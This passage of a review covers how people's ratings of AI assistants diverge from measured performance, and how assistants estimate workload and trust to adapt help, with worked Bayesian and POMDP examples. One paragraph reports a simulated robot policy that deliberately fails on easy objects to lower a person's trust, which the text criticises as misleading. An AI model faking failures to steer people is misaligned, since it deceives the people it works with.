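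*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) also found only a weak link between scores and ratings, in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Each of 241 people played with two of eight bots and rated their teamwork. The correlation between the team's score and the rating was 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. Excluding a bot that moved at random lowered the correlation to 0.20, or 4% of the variation. Visible blunders may explain some of the rest. Players could press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses after a bot played a card came when the bot's information already showed that the card was unplayable. Such moves were rare when the bots played one another. An assistant's rating may therefore depend more on a few obvious mistakes than on its average results.

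People can also prefer the assistant they perform better with. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) used a cooking game in which a person and an AI chef make and deliver soup. They trained one AI chef with extra rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as putting onions in the pot, and varied these from game to game so that it learned many styles of play. In the first experiment, 59 people compared it with a chef trained in the standard way. Teams with the new chef scored higher in four of five kitchens, and most players preferred it in the same four.

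In the second experiment, 116 people could adjust those rewards to encourage or discourage each job. With score held constant, people rated a chef they could control as more enjoyable and more effective than one with fixed or hidden settings, and they were most likely to choose it for the last round. In three of the kitchens, players also favoured settings that made the chef more predictable, although other settings would on average have scored as well or better. Players earned a bonus for every dish, so some probably gave up money for predictability.

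The way help arrives can change ratings without changing results. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding puzzles and a budget that fell by one cent a second and five cents for every move the AI made. One group pressed a button to get help, another set a timer that triggered help after a period of inactivity, and a third had no AI. The two groups with help performed about equally well, but the timer group had a better opinion of the AI. The timer group also finished with less money than the group without AI, so a test based only on users' opinions would probably overrate the timer.

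Ratings can improve with familiarity while results do not. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) compared ten teams of three people with twelve teams of two people and an AI called Alice. Each team steered a virtual spacecraft through rings in three sessions on different days. The teams with Alice passed through fewer rings overall, and the difference was significant in the second and third sessions but not in the first. Over the three sessions, trust in Alice rose significantly, and people came to rate Alice about as helpful as the human in the same role.

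Alice was a trained member of the research team who spoke through a voice changer, so the experiment shows how people behave when they believe a teammate is an AI, not how well an actual AI would do the job. People on Alice's teams talked less and moved their controls more often, which may have upset the coordination. The study ran all the human teams before the Alice teams, so other differences between the groups could also have affected the results. Even so, trust rose on the Alice teams while the gap in results remained, and anyone who judged those teams by their questionnaires would have thought they were catching up.

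### Help that takes effort

Cognitive forcing means designing an assistant so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people: asking for the person's own decision first, making the person wait for the AI's recommendation, and showing the recommendation only on request. Compared with ordinary displays of a recommendation and its explanation, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. A team that chose the version its users liked best would therefore have rejected the designs that best prevented overreliance.

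The most detailed recent evidence comes from Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*. They had 297 people write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an interface that prompted them to specify the brief's reader, purpose and scope, and then suggested ways to divide the task before the AI wrote a draft. The others used an ordinary chat window beside the document. Everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief.

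People who answered the questions wrote better first briefs. An AI judge scored these briefs 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, a modest gain of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters who read a sample of 107 briefs found a larger difference of 0.44 points. The same people who wrote better briefs rated the AI as less helpful, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and felt less in control. They also reported a higher workload, 4.7 instead of 4.0 on a shortened NASA-TLX that ran from 1 to 10. Yeh and Wickens would expect this when people put more effort into a task.

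On the second brief, the difference in workload had almost disappeared, but the earlier group still wrote slightly better and gave the AI clearer instructions. In a survey three days later, 65% of them remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others. The memory result is less certain than the rest because only 159 people answered the survey, and those who had written better first briefs were more likely to return for it.

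The users were not necessarily wrong about how helpful the AI was. The extra questions lengthened the first task from 16 minutes to 28. A person with six briefs to write in a morning might reasonably call that unhelpful, even if each brief came out a little better. Whether ratings disagree with performance depends on what counts as performance, and the users may have been considering time while the judges considered only quality. The users also gave their ratings before they wrote the second brief, so they could not have taken its improvement into account.

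### Developers who felt faster

Time is easier to measure than quality, but people misjudge it too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

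The developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to compare the time they had spent with a guess about how long the task would otherwise have taken. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, since an hour of watching a model write code may seem shorter if watching feels easier than writing. Workload ratings similarly reflect effort rather than results.

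The slowdown is less certain than its fame suggests. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-analysed the data with a method suited to small samples and found a range from 0.2% faster to 42% slower, which just includes no effect. It also points out that "24% more hours" is as fair a summary as "19% slower". The 19% figure averages the proportional change in each task, so short and long tasks count equally, whereas long tasks count for more in total hours. The evidence that the developers misjudged their speed is much stronger, because even the most favourable end of the range is far from 20% faster.

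The trial also tested tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first trial, with a range from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new participants, the estimate is a 4% cut, with a range from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but does not trust these figures as a measure of how much.

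METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) says the new data are an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools, mainly because of self-selection. Some developers were no longer willing to work without AI, so the experiment lost people and tasks for which AI may have helped most. It also paid less than the first trial, and some participants ran several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. Some developers report very large speedups, and they may be right this time, but the first trial gives good reason not to rely on their reports.

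People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about their speed and the value of their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Both answers can be honest. For example, a researcher may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week. If they would never have spent a week on it, the time saved overstates the dashboard's value.

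### What performance measures leave out

A stopwatch or a score usually measures performance better than a person's ratings do, but ratings also contain information about the person. When a controller keeps results steady through extra effort, a rating of 90 for effort may be the only sign of strain that an assistant without sensors gets. Several weeks of such ratings would be a reason to change the job, even if nothing had gone wrong.

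Ratings also give some idea of whether people will keep using a tool. Raghavan and Perlman suggest that people's impressions of a system, accurate or not, may predict their later use of it better than measured speed does. Continued use affects the total benefit. Suppose one assistant improves work by 10% but only 30% of staff keep using it, while another improves work by 5% and 80% keep using it. Averaged over all staff, the first yields a gain of 3% and the second 4%. Many of the early aiding systems that Andes and Rouse described failed because too few people kept using them.

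Other ratings reflect people's sense of dignity. The players in Mayer and colleagues' game wanted to contribute, but a partner that took their targets left them little to do. Many people would object to watching an assistant do their job, even if the results improved. Measuring output can't capture that objection, and a company that dismisses it as bias misunderstands its employees' complaint.

McDonald and Gonzalez argue that satisfying people's preferences should count as part of how well a person and an AI do together. On this view, people who give up a few points in a cooking game to have a partner they can control aren't making a mistake, since they are playing partly for enjoyment. The argument is strongest when the person with the preference also bears the consequences. It is much weaker for air traffic control, where a pleasant but less effective assistant puts passengers at risk.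 A controller's preference is a good reason to choose between two equally safe assistants, but it can't justify choosing a less safe one.

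## How can measurements and ratings be combined into one decision?

Suppose a workload classifier flags an air traffic controller as overloaded, but the controller reports little effort. The assistant still has to either hide the minor alerts or leave them on the screen. To choose, it needs an estimate of how likely the controller is to be overloaded and a value for how good or bad each outcome would be. Data can improve the estimate, but people have to set the values. If designers merge the estimate and the values into one score, they will find it hard to tell which was wrong when the assistant makes a bad choice.

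### Estimating overload from two signals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, takes care of the estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(signal | overloaded) / P(signal | not overloaded)

Here P(signal | overloaded) is the probability of getting the signal from an overloaded controller.

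Suppose the controller is overloaded 30% of the time in traffic like this, which gives odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The classifier detects 80% of overload and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. An alarm is therefore eight times as likely under overload, so it raises the odds to 3.43, a probability of 0.77. Then the controller reports low effort. Controllers do this 20% of the time when overloaded and 50% when not, so the rating multiplies the odds by 0.4, which lowers them to 1.37, a probability of 0.58.

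Now suppose that hiding alerts gains 4 points if the controller is overloaded and costs 6 if not, because a controller with capacity to spare loses useful information. Leaving the screen alone scores 0. If p is the probability of overload, hiding alerts is worth on average

4p − 6(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is above 0.6. After the alarm alone, the assistant should hide the alerts. After the rating it should not, even though overload is still more likely than not. If the 4 and the 6 changed places, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and the same rating would make no difference.

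### Overlapping signals and biased ratings

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the signals are independent once the controller's state is known. Traffic can easily break this assumption. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, Stein (1985) had ten controllers rate their workload every minute during simulations. Three measures of activity (how closely aircraft clustered, how often controllers handed them to the next sector, and how often they changed heading) together predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.85. If heavy traffic also causes the classifier's false alarms, they will come mostly in minutes when low ratings are rare. If a low rating accompanies only 30% of false alarms instead of 50%, the probability of overload is 0.70, and the assistant should hide the alerts after all.

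Duplicate signals cause larger errors. A second classifier that uses the same electrodes and always agrees with the first adds no information, but an assistant that multiplied in the second alarm as if it were independent evidence would raise its estimate from 0.58 to 0.92. Measuring how often each combination of signals occurs in each state avoids this error but takes far more data, since ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations.

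A biased rating does no harm if the assistant knows about the bias. Fincannon and Ahlstrom (2014), in *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)*, note that controllers tend to use only the low and middle parts of workload scales, presumably because they are experts used to heavy traffic. If overloaded controllers actually give low ratings 40% of the time, the probability in the example is 0.73, and an assistant that assumed 20% would wrongly leave the alerts on the screen. Stein also found that experienced controllers reported considerably different workloads for the same level of activity, so figures that are accurate for one controller may be wrong for another. Bias can also change once people learn how the assistant uses their ratings. For example, a controller who dislikes having alerts hidden can keep them all on the screen by always reporting low effort.

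Often nobody knows these probabilities well. In *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) assume only that errors stay within certain bounds. If a driver reports trust of 60 and the error is at most 10, the true value lies between 50 and 70, and other evidence can narrow the range. They had 20 people use a self-driving car in a simulator and rate their trust, workload and perceived risk at some of the stops. They also recorded once per second whether the driver was using the automation. Their software kept the set of all states consistent with the evidence and re-estimated its model of the driver when no states remained.

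For 11 of the 20 drivers, the sets overlapped with at least 75% of later self-reports. The method could not handle five others, three because they never switched the automation on or off during the first part of the drive and two because they crashed. The size of the sets matters as much as their accuracy. One driver's reports always matched, but the set covered 38% of all possible values on average, so a match was easy to get. Another driver's reports also always matched, even though the set covered less than 1% of possible values.

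Many assistants make no such estimate. Only ten of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed model uncertainty about the person at all.

### States that change over time

A controller who was overloaded a minute ago is probably still overloaded, but the assistant's help may change that. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models both effects. "Partially observable" means that the assistant has only indirect evidence of the person's state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the assistant's action. The designer lists the possible states, actions and observations, and sets a reward. The designer also estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each state is to produce each observation.

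The assistant keeps a belief, b(s), which is the probability of each state s. After taking action a and observing o, it computes the new belief for each state s′:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of the next state, P(o | s′) corrects it by Bayes' rule, and the symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the belief in overload was 0.58. If the assistant leaves the alerts unchanged, and overload then persists for another minute with probability 0.9 and begins with probability 0.1, the predicted probability of overload is 0.56. The belief then falls to 0.22 if the classifier raises no alarm and rises to 0.91 if it raises another. The assistant can also plan ahead by choosing an action for its effect on later states.

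Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a POMDP for a game in which people searched buildings for gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time. A search took seven seconds in heavy armour and three in light, but anyone wearing light armour who met gunmen lost another 20 seconds. The hidden states were trust and workload, each low or high. The observations were whether people followed the advice and how long they took to decide. The assistant could vary only how much it displayed. It could show the robot's report and advice alone, add a bar for the sensor reading, or add both the bar and seven thermal images.

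The researchers estimated the probabilities from 196 people who used each display in turn. In the fitted model, people with high trust followed the advice 98% of the time and people with low trust almost never did, so "trust" here means little more than a tendency to follow the advice. More information did not always raise trust. In most situations, high trust was most likely to turn low when people saw the thermal images, because they could see for themselves when the robot was wrong.

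The reward combined the seconds people lost through their choice of armour with the seconds they spent deciding. When both had equal weight, so that the goal was to minimize total time, the assistant never displayed the thermal images. When the choice of armour had a weight of 0.91, one second lost through that choice counted as much as ten spent deciding, and the assistant displayed the images when it was nearly certain that trust was high.

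In tests with another 197 people, the adaptive versions fell between the fixed low and high displays on both decision quality and speed. The version with a weight of 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than the fixed medium display. Adapting therefore gave designers more compromises to choose from, but it did not beat every fixed display on both measures. In their model, Akash and colleagues also assume that trust affects only agreement and workload affects only response time, which they concede may be wrong. A person who distrusts the advice may well take longer to respond because they are checking it.

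*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) models only trust, on a scale from 1 to 7. A person and a robot arm cleared three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot chose which object to pick up next and observed whether the person stepped in to take it instead. The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, and lost 9 if it broke the glass. If the person stepped in, the team earned nothing. The researchers used questionnaires from 222 people to estimate how the robot's successes and failures affected trust, and how trust affected interventions. In the tests that followed, the robot estimated trust from people's actions, without questionnaires.

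A robot that ignored trust went for the glass first because it was worth the most, and people often stopped it. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles. People intervened on the glass 31% less often with the trust-aware robot in an online test with 201 people, and 71% less often in a test with 20 people and a real robot arm. Team scores were significantly higher in both tests. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

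The robot never failed in these tests. Chen and colleagues also simulated one that dropped the glass nine times out of ten and could fail on purpose. Under the best policy, the robot tried the can first to see whether the person would step in. If the person did not, it deliberately failed with the bottles to lower their trust, so that they would take the glass themselves. This policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximized trust. Higher trust is therefore a poor goal for an unreliable assistant. Faking failures also misleads people, and an assistant that can speak could instead warn them that it often drops glasses.

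### What to aim for

A POMDP finds actions that earn a high reward, but designers have to define that reward. Suppose a company has three versions of an assistant for air traffic controllers and knows how each performs and how controllers rate it.

| Version | Conflicts spotted, out of 100 | Average rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 50 |
| B | 92 | 70 |
| C | 88 | 90 |

A weighted sum multiplies performance by a weight w and the rating by 1 − w, and adds the results. With w at 0.5 the company picks C, at 0.9 it picks B, and at 0.95 it picks A. The effect of the weights depends on the scales, so if controllers had rated the versions out of 5 instead of 100, the company would pick A with equal weights. A weighted sum also lets a high enough rating make up for any number of missed conflicts, and a small change in weights can be enough to favour flattery.

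The company could let users set some of the weights. In McDonald and Gonzalez's cooking game, the AI chef earned one point for every dish the team delivered. It also gained or lost a point each time it did a job the player had chosen to encourage or discourage. The chef received the current weights as an input, so players could change them without retraining it. But a preference can easily outweigh the goal if nobody checks how often each reward is given. Each soup needs three onions, so a chef encouraged to add onions could earn three points for filling a pot and only one for delivering the soup.

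Another option is to maximize performance while requiring a minimum rating. With a floor of 60, the company rejects A and picks B. The assistant gets no credit for ratings above the floor, so it has no incentive to please people further. The floor needs a justification, such as evidence that controllers stop using assistants they rate below 60. A few people may find the assistant unbearable even when the average rating is above the floor, so it may be better to set a floor for each person or group.

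A strict order of priorities puts performance first and uses ratings only to break ties. Under this rule, the company would choose A. But measured results hardly ever tie exactly, so ratings would almost never affect the decision. The company could instead treat versions within two points of the best as equal, in which case it would choose B. It should then compare every later version with a fixed standard. If it compared each version only with the previous one, performance could fall ten points over five updates without breaking the rule.

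A system can combine these forms. Moghaddam and Alipour describe an imaginary factory aisle where a fixed rule keeps robots at a safe distance from people, while the robots learn when to explain themselves or ask a question. Similarly, an assistant for air traffic controllers should never trade away the minimum distance between aircraft, and it should keep ratings above a set minimum to protect controllers from constant strain. A weighted sum may be enough for a writing assistant whose users set the weights themselves.

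### Missing ratings

All of these rules need ratings, and people don't skip them at random. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, an article from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes a method in which a light prompts air traffic controllers, usually every two minutes, to rate their workload by pressing one of five buttons. If a controller hasn't answered after 20 seconds, the light goes out and the system records the missing answer. Busy controllers put off answering until they have finished more urgent work, and under heavy pressure they stop answering.

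A missing answer is also evidence about overload. Suppose controllers ignore 40% of prompts when overloaded and 5% otherwise. Silence is then eight times as likely under overload, which makes it as strong a signal as the classifier's alarm. It would raise the probability of overload from 0.3 to 0.77. An assistant that replaced missing ratings with the controller's average would treat some of the worst minutes of the shift as ordinary.

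In consumer products, silence usually means much less. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes language-model services in which users often rate fewer than a few per cent of interactions and dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. The paper corrects for this by sorting interactions into topics and weighting each topic by its share of all interactions instead of its share of ratings:

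estimated quality = Σ (n_c / N) × (y_c / m_c)

where N is the number of interactions, n_c is the number on topic c, m_c is how many of those users rated, and y_c is how many of the ratings were positive.

Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 conversations about writing and 2,000 about spreadsheets. Users rate 80 of the writing conversations, 72 of them positively, and 200 of the spreadsheet conversations, 100 of them positively. The raw approval rate is 61%. Counting each writing rating as 100 conversations and each spreadsheet rating as ten gives a corrected estimate of 82%.

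Reweighting by topic works only if the people who rate a topic are typical of everyone who asked about it. If 90% of writing users are satisfied but the dissatisfied ones are three times as likely to respond, only 75% of the writing ratings will be positive, and reweighting won't correct this. The company would have to ask a random sample of users and work hard to get answers from nearly all of them. Reweighting also can't recover ratings from situations where nobody answers, which may include a controller's busiest minutes.

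### When to ask

Asking for a rating is worthwhile only if the answer could change what the assistant does and the improvement outweighs the interruption. After the alarm in the earlier example, the assistant would hide the alerts, for an expected gain of 1.74 points. If it asks first, there is a 27% chance that the user gives a low rating. The assistant would then leave the alerts alone, avoiding an expected loss of 0.22 points. Asking is therefore worth 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06 points. This value is very small even though the rating can reverse the decision, because a reversal is unlikely and avoids only a small loss.

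The same question is worth 0.72 points when the belief in overload is exactly 0.6, where the assistant has no reason to prefer either action. At 0.3 or 0.95 the question is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the decision. An assistant that asks every two minutes therefore wastes most of its questions if it uses the answers only to choose its next action. The answers may still be useful for later training.

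Researchers disagree about how much interrupting people for ratings harms their performance. Tattersall and Foord (1996), in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, found that people were worse at following a moving target while giving a rating, whether they spoke it or pressed a button. The SKYbrary article cites a 1995 air traffic control experiment in which keyboard ratings slightly reduced performance but spoken ones did not, and a 1994 study that found the method unintrusive. The difference may be partly due to the tasks, since following a moving target needs constant attention, while a controller can sometimes wait for a quiet moment to give a rating.

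Assistants can also ask fewer questions and choose less disruptive moments to ask them. Jeevanandam and Jain questioned drivers only while the car was stopped at a stop sign or red light. They also identified which states predicted each driver's use of the automation. One driver tended to use it when perceived risk was low and trust was high, regardless of workload, so a deployed assistant would not need to ask that driver about workload. However, an assistant that asks only at stops gets no ratings from the middle of a construction zone, where they might matter most.

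Some assistants can estimate trust without asking questions. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) estimates it from the robot's record of successes and failures, using earlier findings that failures usually affect trust more than successes do. This requires no effort from the person, but the estimate will be wrong for anyone who did not notice the failures. The robot that reached for the can of fish learned about trust differently, by doing something fairly safe and watching how the person reacted.

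Chatbot users often volunteer corrections, so collecting them requires no extra interruption. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared answers that models had revised with and without such feedback. The revisions based on feedback fixed the problems significantly more often. But when a fix was possible only because of the feedback, language models acting as judges frequently preferred the version that still had the problem. A company that relies on such judges to decide whether user feedback is worth collecting will therefore tend to undervalue it.

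## Does adjusting help from moment to moment improve performance?

Several small experiments have found that people work better when help arrives as they get busy than when similar help arrives at random. Few of them tested whether constant help would work just as well, and in one drone experiment it did. Whether live adjustment is worthwhile therefore depends largely on the drawbacks of giving help when nobody needs it. It also depends on solving a control problem, because when help works, the user appears to need it less and the system tends to switch it off.

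### Help that removes its own trigger

The simplest policy for live adjustment is a threshold controller like the one in Toulouse, which turns help on when a workload index rises above a set level and off when it falls below. Engineers call this negative feedback because the help counteracts the rise in workload that triggered it. Positive feedback would give more work to people who are already busy and take work away from people who have little to do.

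Suppose heavy traffic puts an air traffic controller's index at 70, and hiding the minor alerts lowers it by 20. Every 30 seconds, the assistant checks whether the average index is above the threshold of 60. At the first check the index is 70, so the assistant hides the alerts. At the second it is 50, so the assistant brings them back, and by the third it is 70 again. The alerts come and go for as long as the traffic stays this heavy.

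The error is to treat a reading of 50 as a sign that the controller no longer needs help, when the reading would be 70 without it. Two separate thresholds correct this if they are far enough apart. Let u be the index without help and e the amount by which help lowers it. Help turns on when u is above the upper threshold and turns off when u − e is below the lower one. The cycle needs both to be true for the same traffic, which is impossible if

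upper threshold − lower threshold ≥ e

With thresholds of 65 and 45, the alerts stay hidden while the index is at 50. They return only when it falls below 45, and by then it would be below 65 even without help. With a gap of exactly e, the index therefore falls below the lower threshold only when the controller could cope alone. A narrower gap brings the cycle back, and a wider one keeps the alerts hidden longer than necessary.

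Designers rarely know e precisely, because it differs between people and probably grows with the number of alerts to hide. A noisy index will also cross well-separated thresholds by chance. For these reasons, designers often add time limits. *Dynamic Difficulty Using Brain Metrics of Workload* (Afergan, Peck and colleagues, 2014) describes such a system. People in a simulator steered several drones at once while forehead sensors used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain. The program removed a drone when workload seemed too high and added one when it seemed too low. It acted only when its average confidence over eight seconds was above 80%, and then made no further change for 20 seconds. It also never removed a drone with an obstacle in its path, because the operator might be working on that one.

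Limiting how often the assistant can make changes slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If the assistant in the example could change the display only once every five minutes, the alerts would appear or disappear every five minutes. A controller whose traffic doubled just after a change would also have to wait almost five minutes for help.

Another remedy is to keep help on until the person has finished a particular piece of work. In *Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress*, Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2006) built a message scheduler for soldiers. When EEG readings indicated high workload, the scheduler sent low-priority radio messages to a handheld screen as text. It continued after workload fell, until the soldier had caught up and clicked a button to confirm it. Otherwise, a soldier might have heard a new message before reading the earlier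 ones that explained it. An assistant for air traffic controllers could similarly hide minor alerts until the controller had resolved the conflict that caused the rush.

The index can also lead a controller of this kind to make the wrong change. Early versions of a NASA system responded to whether an EEG index of engagement was rising or falling. Prinzel and colleagues point out that such a system may automate a task for someone whose engagement is still far below normal, merely because it has risen since the last reading. Their later version compared the index with the person's own baseline.

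### The same help at other times

Prinzel and colleagues used this version in 2001 to test whether the timing of help matters. Thirty-six people kept a drifting circle centred with a joystick while they counted occasional high tones. The index was

20β / (α + θ)

where β is the strength of the faster brain rhythms that accompany alertness, and α and θ are the strengths of two slower ones. The program recalculated it every two seconds from the last 20 seconds of data. Under negative feedback, it took over the tracking when the index rose above the person's resting average and handed the joystick back when the index fell below it.

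In one group of twelve people, each person's own brain activity controlled the switching. Another twelve formed a yoked control group, each getting the same switches as a partner in the first group. The remaining twelve got a similar number of switches at random times. These comparisons were necessary because frequent switching can help by itself. Prinzel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which six pilots tracked better when automation went on and off every 15 seconds than when it did so every 30 or 60.

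The group that controlled its own switching had an average tracking error of 8.55, compared with 11.06 in the yoked group and 10.45 in the random group. It rated its workload at 64 on the NASA-TLX on average, compared with about 88 in the other two groups. These averages include a second trial that everyone did, either under positive feedback or with switches copied from a positive-feedback trial. The advantage came from negative feedback, under which the first group tracked better, counted tones more accurately and reported less workload than in any other combination of group and feedback.

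This is good evidence that timing mattered in that task, although the difference in tracking between the groups was only just statistically significant. It is weaker evidence about overload, because the program took over whenever the engagement index rose above the average for a person sitting quietly. The experiment also had no group that tracked by hand throughout, so it is hard to say how much the automation helped in total.

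Under negative feedback, the system switched 69 times in 16 minutes, or about once every 14 seconds. The researchers considered this a good sign because an index that responds to the task should produce short, regular cycles under negative feedback and longer, less regular ones under positive feedback. But an air traffic controller whose screen changed that often would probably want the system turned off.

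The same data show that a live loop's records can easily mislead a reader. Under negative feedback, the program turned the automation on when the index was high, so the index averaged 11.45 while the automation was on and 8.23 while people tracked by hand. A manager who saw only those averages might conclude that automation made people work harder. Under positive feedback the pattern was reversed, with averages of 8.10 for automation and 11.91 for tracking by hand.

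Afergan and colleagues compared their drone system with random changes in a more varied task. Twelve people guided between three and seven drones to targets while avoiding no-fly zones that moved. Each did ten minutes with changes based on brain signals and ten minutes in which the program added or removed drones at random intervals of 20 to 40 seconds. An average of 3.25 drones entered a no-fly zone with the brain-based changes and 5 with the random ones, a reduction of 35%. People also corrected their mistakes sooner, so the drones flew about half as far inside the zones. The number of successful flights did not differ between the two conditions.

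The effect was consistent, since at least ten of the twelve people did better on each of the four measures that improved. That the system worked at all is a little surprising, because the researchers had trained its classifier on a memory task with flashing squares and then applied it to drones. But people had slightly fewer drones to manage on average in the brain-based trial (4.41 compared with 4.69), which may explain a small part of the improvement, although the difference was not significant. Removing a drone also had no penalty in the simulator. The researchers told participants that other operators would take over the missing drones, and in a real team those operators would have had more to do.

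Yoked and random comparisons are also limited because badly timed help can do harm, for example by handing back the joystick when the person isn't ready. They therefore measure both the benefit of good timing and the harm of bad timing. If the harm is large, timed help can easily outperform yoked or random help without being much better than no help.

### When leaving help on is just as good

Wilson and Russell's 2007 drone experiment included a comparison that the other two lacked. It used body signals to detect when ten operators were overloaded and, according to Afergan and colleagues, then slowed the aircraft. Successful weapon releases rose from 30% to 80% when the help was tuned to each operator. Help at random times produced a much smaller gain and disrupted the skilled operators, presumably because they had to adjust to changes they did not need. But leaving the help on throughout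 worked about as well as timing it.

Ten operators are too few to rule out a moderate difference between the last two. Still, the improvement from 30% to 80% is evidence that slower aircraft are easier to manage, but not that deciding when to slow them requires electrodes. The comparison with random help alone would not have shown this.

Some arithmetic shows why timed help can do much better than random help and still be no better than constant help. Suppose a controller is overloaded for a share p of the time, and help gains g points during overload and costs c points otherwise. A classifier detects a share d of overload and raises false alarms for a share f of the remaining time. Constant help is then worth on average

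pg − (1 − p)c

and help triggered by the classifier is worth

pdg − (1 − p)fc

In the earlier example, the controller was overloaded 30% of the time, the classifier detected 80% of overload with a 10% false-alarm rate, and hiding alerts gained 4 points when the controller needed it. With these figures, the assistant helps 31% of the time. The table compares it with an assistant that always helps and one that helps at random 31% of the time.

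| When help is on | Average value if unneeded help costs 6 | Average value if unneeded help costs 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | −3.00 | 1.06 |
| When the classifier detects overload | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| At random, 31% of the time | −0.93 | 0.33 |

When unneeded help does a lot of harm, only triggered help is worth having. When it does almost none, triggered help is worth almost three times as much as random help, but constant help is better still because it also covers the 20% of overload that the classifier misses. With these figures, the classifier is worth using only if unneeded help lowers performance by more than about 0.38 points. Brighter warnings for urgent conflicts may do less harm than that, in which case an assistant could leave them on. Hiding information almost certainly does more harm than that.

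The drawbacks of adjusting are easy to overlook if the experiment doesn't measure them. Slower drones take longer to reach their targets, which could matter a great deal in a real mission but doesn't necessarily affect the percentage of successful releases. Constant help may also reduce people's skill or attention over months, which a session of an hour or two can't measure.

### Help with a measurable cost

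Dorneich and colleagues did measure what users lost because of their message scheduler. Eight men, each playing a platoon leader, walked a marked route through a field in Minneapolis. Over the radio, they kept running counts of civilians, enemies and friendly forces, and told three squads when to move. A handheld computer interrupted them twice a minute with an arithmetic problem. The EEG classifier distinguished high from low workload with more than 70% accuracy for every participant and up to 95% for some.

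During busy periods, the scheduler raised accuracy from 67% to 96% on the counts and from 68% to 96% in directing the squads. Neither improved significantly in quiet periods. With the scheduler, participants also rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration lower in the busy periods and were more confident in their performance.

At the end of each busy period, the researchers asked participants three questions about the low-priority messages. Participants got 30% right without the scheduler. With it they got none right, because it had delayed the messages and they hadn't yet had time to read them. The loss might have been temporary, but a message to a soldier that seems unimportant when it arrives can become important before anyone reads it.

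Dorneich and colleagues argued from the start that such drawbacks were a reason to use the scheduler only when workload was high, which is when a classifier's benefits outweigh them. However, they only compared using the scheduler with not using one. The busy and quiet periods differed mainly in the pace of radio traffic, which an assistant could measure without putting electrodes on a soldier. A simple rule that sent low-priority messages to the screen whenever the radio was busy might therefore have produced the same improvement.

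### Lower workload and better work

A lower workload index does not necessarily mean better performance. In the Toulouse experiment, each of the twelve student controllers completed two 15-minute scenarios, one in which the display could simplify in response to the EEG index and one in which it could not. Aricò and colleagues found that the index was lower during heavy traffic when the display could adapt, but found no difference during light traffic. The system also switched on more often in heavy traffic than in light, as its designers intended.

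Workload ratings on the NASA-TLX were slightly lower with the adaptive display, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). The students answered the questionnaire once for the whole scenario, including the easy minutes when they needed little help, which may have hidden a real effect during the busy minutes.

The researchers measured performance by averaging the time students took for seven actions, such as handing an aircraft to the next sector or displaying its route, and adjusting for the number of aircraft. The students were faster with the adaptive display, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045). With twelve people, this result is about as uncertain as the questionnaire result, which just missed significance. Working faster is useful, but the researchers did not report whether students kept aircraft further apart or missed fewer conflicts.

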